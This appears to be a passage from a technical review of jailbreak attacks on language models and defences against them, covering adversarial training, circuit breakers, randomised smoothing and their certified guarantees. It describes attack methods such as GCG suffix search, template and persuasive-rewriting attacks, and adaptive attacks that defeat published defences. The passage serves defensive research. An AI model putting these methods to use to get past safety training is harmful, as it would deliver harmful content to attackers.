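Best-of-N made 100 tries at each of the 159 requests to GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests, at a total cost of about $9. A search that uses a model's gradients needs far more computation for each step than Best-of-N needs for each try.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure risk against the number of arithmetic operations an attack has used, including those needed to run the target model and any second model that writes prompts. They plot how the share of requests that have succeeded rises with this total, and report how much computation the attack needs to reach 50 per cent. They compare GCG and PAIR with a low-computation attack that picks one of eight fixed prompt templates at random for each try. Like random augmentation, the template attack doesn't learn from earlier replies.

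These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with up to ten tries at each of 200 requests:

| Model size (parameters) | Computation to 50% success, templates | Computation to 50% success, GCG | Success after ten tries, templates | Success after ten tries, GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 8 trillion operations | 20 trillion | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13 trillion | 174 trillion | 98% | 81% |
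| 7 billion | 23 trillion | 400 trillion | 94% | 73% |

GCG took 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack took less than 3 times as much. Both increases are partly due to larger models taking more computation to run. An attacker who wants to save computation would choose the templates, so a developer who tests only with GCG would overestimate the protection that a larger model gives.

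Further training doesn't always increase the computation an attack needs either. For Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the template attack needed 52 trillion operations after supervised fine-tuning, 41 trillion after preference optimisation and 26 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took somewhat more computation to attack with templates and PAIR, but GCG's success rate against it rose from 36 to 67 per cent. The computation needed for the template attack on that version also varied about fivefold between types of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and ten tries is very few compared with Best-of-N.

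*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested current commercial models with a different kind of attack, TAP, in which a second language model revises the prompt over several steps. The first step produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 on Fable 5.1. By the third step, further revision added little. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 had no repeated steps.

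Variation between requests would also produce early successes. More than half of the Best-of-N successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came in the first 1 per cent of the tries, but the success rate still nearly doubled by the end. We can't tell from a few steps of TAP whether thousands of random tries would break the remaining requests. None of the random-noise experiments described here included a leading model from 2026, so the attack's current success rates could be much lower than those of 2024.

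### The failure rate a defender needs

To keep the chance of success after N tries at or below s, the chance of failure on each try must satisfy

$$p\le 1-(1-s)^{1/N}.$$

When s is small, this is close to s/N. The table gives the highest tolerable failure rate per try for a single request, assuming the tries are independent.

| Tries | Success held to 1% | Success held to 10% | Success held to 50% |
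| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 25 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 37 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

A refusal rate of 99.9 per cent under random typos would be excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker with 100 tries would still have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

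Across a set of requests, an average failure rate of s/N per try is always low enough to keep the attacker's success rate after N tries at or below s, even if p varies widely between requests or the tries are not independent. The average can be higher if the failures are concentrated on a few requests, but it can never exceed s. The classifier on Gemma-2-9B held the attacker to 10 per cent success after 100 tries even though it failed on 4.4 per cent of tries, 44 times the 0.1 per cent that would guarantee this limit. A developer would have to repeat each request many times before counting on such concentration.

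To show with 95 per cent confidence that a request's failure rate, p, is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million tries without a harmful answer. Testers can extrapolate from smaller samples, as Feng and colleagues do, but their estimate then depends on the disputed shape of the curve. If a provider can reliably stop an attacker after 100 tries, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough to hold the attacker's chance of success to 1 per cent. Confirming that rate takes about 30,000 tries per request.

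## Training against worst-case prompts

To keep a persistent attacker's success rate low, a developer has to remove failures that random testing would rarely find. Adversarial training searches for such failures and updates the model on each one it finds. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and early attempts on language models achieved little. Since 2024, several groups have made it work on language models, at least against the attacks they tested.

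### The min-max objective

Adversarial training nests one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

This is the worst-case risk with a smoothly varying loss L in place of the 0-or-1 loss, where θ denotes the model's parameters. The inner step holds the parameters fixed and searches the allowed set Δ for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The two steps alternate because each update can change which perturbation is worst.

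For a language model, each training example contains a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful response ŷ. The inner search usually looks for the perturbation that makes this particular harmful response most likely:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The outer update then lowers the sum of three terms:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\hat\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\hat\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

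The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The third uses an ordinary request x_u and its normal answer y_u, with no perturbation. Without this third term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

Mazeika and colleagues originally used −log(1 − p) as the second term, where p is the probability of the harmful response. Its gradient is p/(1 − p) times the gradient of log p, so once p has fallen to 1 per cent, it is only about a hundredth as large as the gradient of log p. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, could not train a robust and useful model with this term. They use log p instead, which keeps pushing p down however small it becomes, and add a cut-off to stop training from lowering p too far.

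### Searching in tokens

The most direct way to search for a worst-case prompt is to change the text itself. Mazeika and colleagues did this in R2D2, using GCG to find a suffix that makes a harmful response likely. One full GCG search took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, far too long to repeat for every training example.

They therefore kept a pool of 180 partly optimised prompts. At each of 500 training steps, the program drew eight prompts from the pool, improved each with five GCG steps against the current model, and updated the model on the results. Every 50 steps it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Even with this shortcut, training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

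GCG succeeded against the model trained with R2D2 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models then available. R2D2 also helped against every other attack tested, but it helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR.

### Searching in embeddings and activations

A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues run the inner search on these embeddings. Because the numbers vary continuously, the search can follow the gradient directly instead of testing hundreds of candidate tokens at each step. It adds a small vector to every token's embedding and adjusts these vectors ten times to make the harmful response more likely. Each vector's length is limited to 5 to 10 per cent of the average embedding length, depending on the model.

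The method is called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. A variant, CAPO, replaces the three-term loss with a form of preference optimisation. It compares the trained model with the original, which discourages large changes without needing ordinary requests and answers as training data.

R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial example, while the continuous methods, CAT and CAPO, need 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO. One update of a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

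Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the search further into the model, to its hidden-layer activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions. They expected this training to remove harmful behaviour more effectively because activations should represent more abstract features than embeddings do. A typical set-up, used for comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), runs 16 gradient steps per search and 500 training steps.

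R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many processor hours, because a processor can evaluate many of GCG's candidate prompts at once. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation further by training only a small add-on to the model and running the search on a smaller copy that keeps the most important neurons.

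Sheshadri and colleagues' results also show how much the outer update achieves without an inner search. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time before any extra training. Training towards refusals and away from harmful answers, on unperturbed prompts, cut this to 3.9 per cent. Adding searches in both embeddings and activations cut it to 0.9 per cent. Against PAIR the search mattered more. Training without it raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9 to 14.3 per cent, and training with it lowered the rate to 3.3 per cent. (The judge produced many false alarms, so the true rates may be lower.)

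### Why vectors that match no text can protect against text

Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no token, so no user could send them. One possible reason they are useful in training is that they cover the changes an attacker could make with text. If the allowed vectors included every such change, a model that resisted all of them would resist the text too.

The vectors in CAT are too short for that. Suppose two unrelated tokens have embeddings of average length that lie at right angles. Replacing one with the other moves the embedding √2 times that length, which is 14 to 28 times as far as CAT's limits allow. A suffix also adds tokens that weren't in the training prompt. The protection must therefore come mostly from the model generalising beyond the set it trained on.

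Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result of this kind for a much simpler model. Their linear transformer reads N worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value. An attacker can change the last M examples by up to ρ each. If training perturbed the embeddings by up to ε, the expected error under attack is at most of order

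$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+1,$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. With the σᵢ held fixed, a larger ε in training lowers this limit on the damage from an attack on the *original* input.

That suggests how training on embeddings could help, but the theorem doesn't directly show whether a chatbot will refuse a request. It puts an upper bound on the error without showing that the error falls, and the bound's constant term remains however large the radius ε becomes. Fu and Wang's main experiments on real models also kept ε at 0.05, so they didn't test the predicted benefit of increasing it.

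The experiments confirmed that CAT works on more recent open models. On Qwen2.5-7B, about 13 minutes of training reduced GCG's success rate from 71.2 to 20.6 per cent and PAIR's from 46.2 to 15.2. Fu and Wang then added a penalty that makes the singular values more equal, as the theorem suggests. This lowered the two rates to 16.8 and 13.6 per cent, but on Vicuna-7B, PAIR's rate rose from 7.8 to 16.0. The gains are weak evidence for the theory, because changing the strength of the penalty made little difference and Fu and Wang had also given the safety loss a lower weight than in ordinary CAT.

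### Training solves only the search it runs

The inner search rarely finds the largest loss in Δ for a given prompt, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low value may mean that the model has become robust, or that the search has become bad at finding its failures. When the search targets a single written response, the loss also misses other harmful answers the model might give.

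The search also covers only the kind of perturbation the developer chose, and as Maloyan notes, adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training. *MixAT* (2025) shows how uneven the resulting protection can be. It tested differently trained versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, by attacking them with 40 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Persuasive rewriting paraphrases the request using predefined persuasion strategies, and the last column counts a request if any of seven attacks succeeded on it.

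| Inner search in training | Persuasive rewriting | PAIR | GCG | Any of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Suffix tokens (R2D2) | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Activations (LAT, stronger of two versions) | 30.0 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 52.5 |
| Persuasive rewriting only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Embeddings around rewritten prompts (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

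R2D2 stopped GCG completely but not persuasive rewriting, while training on rewritten prompts had nearly the opposite effect. PAIR's low success rate against R2D2 is probably misleading, because the model also refused 70 per cent of simple harmless requests in this test.

MixAT rewrites the request, then searches the embeddings around the rewritten request, so the small vectors start from many different points. Adding GCG suffixes to its training lowered the last figure from 15 to 7.5 per cent but took eight times as much computation.

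Hu and colleagues argue that searching better around each training prompt can't make up for a set of prompts that covers too little of natural language. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful response to prompts that might produce it. The method generates 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, keeps the 16 most effective, and applies CAT to those.

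They tested each model with five attacks on 100 other requests. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 88 per cent of requests after CAT, 77 per cent after a version of MixAT and 36 per cent after their own method. Most of the successes against the older methods came from natural-looking prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18 per cent after their method and 75 per cent after MixAT. Both parts of the method contributed, since GCG succeeded 20 per cent of the time after training on the generated prompts without an inner search, compared with 8 per cent after the full method.

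They also prove a bound for generated prompts. Suppose the generator's prompts for a given response differ from the real ones by at most τ on average, in total variation. Then the risk measured on generated prompts is within 2Mτ of the real risk, where M is the largest possible loss. For a 0-or-1 loss and τ = 0.1, the bound is 20 percentage points. But nobody knows the real distribution of harmful prompts, so a developer can't check τ.

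### Harder examples and learned attackers

Even with a perfect inner search, the min-max objective averages over requests. A model could resist on nearly all of them and keep a few very weak spots. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give the hardest requests more weight. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average of the losses with a quantity built around

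$$t\,\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/t}\big].$$

When t is large, the formula gives a value close to the ordinary average, and as t shrinks, the value approaches the largest loss. For three requests with losses of 0, 0 and 3, the average is 1, and the formula gives 1.1 at t = 10, 2.0 at t = 1 and 2.9 at t = 0.1. WARDEN adjusts t during training.

The change helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. It reduced average attack success from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent for Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, and from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B trained with CAT. These averages come from only 40 requests and four attacks. Reweighting can't help with a request or a style of prompt that is missing from the training data.

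Other methods replace the fixed search procedure with a language model that learns to attack. *MAGIC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender in turn, holding one fixed while it updates the other. Its equal mix of harmful and harmless requests discourages the defender from refusing everything. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game, where every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender.

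*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models and rejects the zero-sum assumption, on the grounds that an attacker's and a defender's goals are not exact opposites. A learned attacker can rewrite a whole request instead of adding a suffix or a short vector, but the defender can still learn only from attacks that the attacker discovers.

LAT perturbs a model by adding vectors to its activations. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that this explores only straight-line directions near the activations' normal values, while real jailbreaks probably move activations in more complicated ways. The paper's own method has the same limit, although it adds several vectors instead of one.

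### Optimised prompts rarely transfer

Developers could save compute by running one compute-intensive search, storing the prompts it finds, and training many models on them. This would make most sense if a prompt that breaks one model usually breaks others, as "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced GCG in 2023, suggested.

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer between 13 open models from 2023 and 2024. They optimised suffixes on some of the models, applied them to the rest, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Transfer was poor and inconsistent. Suffixes didn't transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model. Meade and colleagues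 could reproduce much of the earlier result on the original models, so they attribute the difference mainly to their wider selection of models.

Suffixes from the combinations of models used in 2023 had almost no effect on any of the six models trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even suffixes optimised directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone often looked safe on plain requests but were much easier to break. Most suffixes that worked on them also worked on new requests from five other datasets.

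However, this doesn't prove that preference optimisation caused the robustness. Developers had also tested several of those six models extensively with human attackers, and the models differ in their data and original training. The search used GCG for at most 24 hours, so a stronger attack might have found more.

Because adversarial prompts transfer poorly between models, adversarial training has to run its inner search against the model being trained and repeat the search as that model changes.

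### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, avoid the inner search. They reason that the model must pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, however an attacker words the prompt, so training can disrupt those states without searching for the prompts that lead to them.

The method compares the activations h of the original model with the activations h′ of the model in training. On harmful text, it minimises

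$$\max\big(0,\cos(h,h')\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the new activations away from those that supported the harmful answer, and the model tends to produce a refusal or nonsense. On ordinary text, a second loss keeps h′ close to h. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts to equal weights. For models that already refuse well, the harmful examples leave out the user's request and keep only the harmful response, because the request would trigger a refusal and the harmful states would never appear.

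Across direct requests and nine kinds of attack, the average success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent. On Mistral-7B it fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for a Mistral model trained with R2D2. The R2D2 model was slightly more resistant to GCG, the attack used in its training, which succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time compared with 11.2.

Attacks that approach a harmful request over several turns were more successful. *D-Judge* (2026) reports that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of five such attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6 to 17.0 per cent. Adding a separate defence, which rewrites the model's replies so that an attacker's program learns less from them, lowered the rate to 3.0 per cent. Circuit breakers still need training examples that include the right harmful states, so they have a coverage problem too, in outputs instead of prompts.

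### What happens when both sides use more computation

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much computation attackers and defenders each need. They mostly studied classifiers, which gave them a clear measure of success and let them compare models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on a mix of examples from the pool and normal ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent.

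Attackers kept the advantage at every model size. In the spam-detection task, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep a 2 per cent success rate. If, for example, the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, the defender would have to use 100 times as much to make the attacker use 10 times as much.

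Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. Before adversarial training, they weren't consistently more robust than smaller ones. But among adversarially trained models, the attacker's advantage shrank as size increased. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, though this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's leading ones. Howe and colleagues point out that an inner search that uses less computation, such as the one in LAT, could improve the defender's position.

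Even with more computation, robustness still depended on the type of attack. Training against GCG suffixes also protected models against BEAST, a weaker method that builds suffixes one token at a time. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker placed the adversarial text nine-tenths of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, but models of every size lost most of theirs when it was placed at the start.

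### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers usually test a defence with existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for 12 published defences, including circuit breakers and other training-based methods. They used a lot of computation and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

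The defences were built for different purposes and tested differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and the study didn't aim to measure how much harder each one made an attack. A defence that fails against a determined expert may still stop someone with less skill or time. But the low attack success rates reported for CAT, LAT, MixAT and the 2026 methods come mostly from standard attacks, and should be treated as lower bounds on the success rate an adaptive attacker could achieve. Those tests also used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, all released by 2025, so they don't show how well adversarial training would protect the leading models of late 2026.

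## Training on noise and voting over noisy copies

Noise training skips the search that makes adversarial training slow. It draws a perturbation δ at random from a distribution r and trains the model to give the correct response anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\big]$$

A developer can make noisy training examples without running the model. But training on them minimises the average loss over random noise, so it hardly penalises failures that random noise rarely triggers. The developer can also use noise when the model answers, by taking a vote over its answers to many noisy copies of each prompt. If those answers are stable under the noise, the result of the vote is guaranteed to stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the prompt, including one chosen by an attacker.

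### Noise training alone in speech recognition

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, directly tested whether noise training without voting helps against an attacker. They trained four speech recognition systems with and without added background noise, echo and small changes in speed, and attacked each system 300 times. The attacker had full access to the system and up to 3,000 steps to find a faint sound that would make the system transcribe a sentence the attacker had chosen.

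| System | Word errors on noisy speech, plain training (%) | Word errors on noisy speech, noise training (%) | Attack success, plain training (%) | Attack success, noise training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1 | 14.4 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| Transformer | 19.9 | 18.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Wav2vec | 5.4 | 5.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Noise training reduced attack success only on the two systems where it also clearly reduced errors on noisy speech. The smaller drop, from 295 successes to 288, could be due to chance. On the first system, the attacker also had to add a louder sound. Changing only the speed of the recordings lowered attack success on that system by about 2 points, so most of the benefit probably came from the background noise and echo.

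Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise training as a standard step, which is reasonable because it did little harm and sometimes helped. It is a weak defence on its own, since the attacker still succeeded at least 74 per cent of the time at the fairly demanding task of producing one exact sentence.

### How a vote turns noise into a guarantee

Smoothing also began with images. The defender adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose a share p of the copies vote for the winning label, and an attacker then moves the image by a distance d. If d is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the two images overlap heavily, and most copies of the attacked image could equally have come from the original. However the classifier behaves, the winning label keeps at least a share

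$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big),$$

a known result that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, recover as a special case of a more general method. The vote can't change while this share is above one half, which holds for every d below σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1 and 99 per cent of the votes, that distance is 0.23. Ford and colleagues' formula gave the same distance to the nearest error, but only if the decision boundary was flat. With voting, the nearest error is guaranteed to be at least that far away, whatever the boundary's shape. The defender has to run the classifier many times, and the classifier has to be right on very noisy images, which noise training teaches it to do.

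Nobody can add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word, so smoothing for language models needs another kind of noise.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first well-known version of this method, which makes up to about 20 copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the user receives one of the answers whose label matches the majority.

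SmoothLLM relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98 per cent of the time against Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Voting over more than six copies of the prompt, each with some characters swapped, cut both rates to below 1 per cent. Against PAIR, which writes its prompts in fluent text, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

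The noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. When 5 per cent of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

Robey and colleagues also gave SmoothLLM a mathematical guarantee. They assume that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. Let α be the probability that a random copy has at least k changes in the suffix. The chance that at least half of N copies are safe is then

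$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If α is 80 per cent, ten copies give a safe result 99.4 per cent of the time.

But k-instability is a property of the attacker's suffix, which the defender doesn't control. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that it rarely holds exactly. As they changed more characters in GCG suffixes written for Llama 2, the attack success rate fell gradually and levelled off above zero. By their fitted curve, an attack still works about 10 per cent of the time after ten consecutive characters have changed.

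They therefore assume only that a suffix with k or more changes works with probability at most ε, which gives a weaker guarantee. For example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten copies are enough to stop an attack 95 per cent of the time.

However, the estimate of ε is an average over many suffixes, while the guarantee requires ε to hold for each one. If a tenth of all suffixes survived every random change and the rest never did, the average would be 10 per cent, but the vote would always fail against the tenth that survived, and those are the suffixes an attacker would look for.

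### Training on masked prompts

A guarantee has to come from the noise itself if it assumes nothing about how fragile an attack is. Hiding most of the prompt in each copy is one way to get such a guarantee. If an attacker changes only a few tokens and each copy shows only a few, many copies will contain none of the changes.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, trained an image classifier on pictures with most pixels removed, then took a vote over its predictions on many such copies of each picture. With 45 of 784 pixels kept, the vote classified handwritten digits with about 97 per cent accuracy. For the median image, they could guarantee that changing 8 or fewer pixels would not alter the result.

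Cheng, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method separates the user's tokens from the fixed text around them, such as the system prompt. In each copy, it keeps a random selection of the user's tokens in their original positions and stops the model from attending to the others. The model then refuses or complies on each copy, and the method takes the majority decision.

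An ordinary model handles prompts with masked tokens badly, so the researchers first fine-tune it on masked safety prompts, each paired with the correct response. They vary the share of tokens kept during training. This counts as noise training because they choose the masked tokens at random.

With 70 per cent of tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent and TAP's from 68.9 to 0.8 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report that benign utility fell only from 96.5 to 94.1 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for SmoothLLM. It is unclear what benign utility measures, because they define it as accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but elsewhere give an MMLU accuracy of 67.9 per cent for the same setting. The comparisons always combine the noise training with the vote, so they don't show how much each contributes.

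### Deriving the masking guarantee

Suppose the user's part of a prompt has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker replaces R. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

$$P_0=\binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If we apply the same random masks to the original and altered prompts, the two masked copies are identical whenever a mask hides all the replaced tokens. The model then votes the same way on both, so only the remaining share of votes, 1 − P₀, can change.

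In the worst case, all of those copies voted for the winner and now vote for the other side. The winner loses 1 − P₀ and the loser gains 1 − P₀, so the margin between them shrinks by twice that amount. If p_A and p_B are the two sides' shares of the vote on the original prompt, the result is safe when

$$p_A-p_B>2(1-P_0).$$

Levine and Feizi proved an equivalent condition for images. A margin can't exceed 1, so the guarantee can hold only if P₀ is above one half.

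The theorem that Cheng and colleagues print has a weaker condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀. Their own proof arrives at 2(1 − P₀), which is 2 − 2P₀, and then states that this gives the theorem. It doesn't, because the printed version requires a margin that is smaller by exactly 1. (A later formula in the same paper, for small k, uses the correct version.)

A simple case shows that the printed condition is false. Suppose each copy keeps half the tokens and the attacker replaces one, so P₀ is 0.5. Any margin above zero then satisfies the printed condition, including a vote where 60 per cent of copies refuse. But half of all copies contain the attacker's token, and a model that complies whenever it sees that token could switch all of them from refusing to complying. The vote to refuse would then drop to 10 per cent.

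The error greatly affects the reported results because the researchers' procedure also uses the printed condition to calculate the certified radius, the number of token changes that provably can't alter the vote. The table compares their median radius with the largest radius the correct condition could allow, even if every copy agreed.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the argument allows | MMLU accuracy (%) |
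| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |

At the recommended setting of 70 per cent, a single replaced token appears in 70 per cent of copies, so P₀ is 0.3 and the required margin is 1.4. The method therefore guarantees nothing at this setting, although the researchers report an average radius of 14.6 tokens for it in their tests with GCG. Even under the printed condition, the 100,000 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence level they used would limit the radius to 7 if every copy agreed.

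The measured attack success rates don't depend on the theorem, so they may still be right. But like the results for adversarial training, they cover only the attacks the researchers ran.

### How few tokens each copy can keep

If a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10 and the attacker replaces one, P₀ is 0.9 and the guarantee needs a majority above 60 per cent. The majority must exceed about 77 per cent with three replaced tokens, and about 97.8 per cent with six, where P₀ is 0.522. With seven, P₀ falls to 0.467 and no majority is large enough. To tolerate 20 replaced tokens, each copy could keep only 3 tokens, and over 99 per cent of the copies would have to agree.

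A developer also has to estimate the size of the majority from a finite number of copies. Even if all the copies agree, the developer needs more than 300 of them to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the majority exceeds 97.8 per cent.

These limits resemble a breakdown point, the corrupted share of the data at which an estimate fails. A vote over copies can withstand corruption of just under half the copies. But each copy contains k tokens, and one bad token is enough to spoil it. If a fraction ε of the tokens is bad, about (1 − ε)^k of the copies are clean, and this stays above one half only while

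$$\varepsilon<1-2^{-1/k}\approx\frac{0.69}{k}.$$

For k = 10 the limit is 6.7 per cent of the tokens, and for k = 3 it is 20.6 per cent. It reaches one half, the breakdown point of the median, only when each copy shows a single token. No model can classify a request from one word, because the meaning of a request depends on several words together, whereas a median can treat each reading separately.

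The limit is a worst case over all possible models. A model that still answers correctly on some copies containing a bad token will withstand more changes, but we can't tell how many more from this argument.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't change the fixed text around the user's prompt, which is realistic if the developer controls the interface. It further assumes that the attacker only replaces tokens one for one. Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their description of the attacker, but the proof compares the two prompts position by position, and inserting one token at the start shifts every token after it.

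A developer could get around this by padding each prompt with blank tokens and treating a suffix as a replacement for the padding. That doesn't help much against GCG, whose suffixes are often 20 tokens long. A suffix of that length makes up half of the prompt when the request is also 20 tokens long, and the guarantee then fails for every k. So the masking argument doesn't cover this kind of attack, even though the method stopped it so well in tests.

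### Worst-case bounds for fixed and randomised defences

Chen and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on worst-case robustness. A stronger attack tightens the upper bound, and a proof gives a lower bound because it holds even against attacks nobody has thought of.

For the upper bound, they built I²-GCG, which searches for a 20-token suffix using the complete defended system instead of the model alone. They tested it on 50 harmful requests with Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Four of the defences were deterministic, meaning they treat the same prompt the same way every time. One of these is a filter that blocks improbable text, and the other three add protective text to the prompt.

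When the attacker optimised suffixes against the undefended Llama-3-8B, these four defences kept the refusal rate between 98 and 100 per cent. The rate fell to zero for all four when the attacker optimised through the defence instead. It was also zero on the other two models, except for 2 per cent with one defence on Llama-2-7B. The judge only checked for standard refusal phrases, so some of the failures may have been useless answers. But both attacks were scored in the same way, so this can't explain such a large difference between them.

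Randomised defences did much better against the same attack. SmoothLLM kept the refusal rate at 62 to 68 per cent, and randomly masking or replacing tokens kept it at 80 to 88 per cent. Chen and colleagues regard these figures as loose upper bounds. The attack has to compare many candidate suffixes, and random changes to the prompt make good and bad candidates hard to tell apart, so the search may miss damaging suffixes that exist. Robey and colleagues had found that an attack adapted to SmoothLLM was no stronger than an ordinary one. That result is as consistent with a failed search as with a robust defence.

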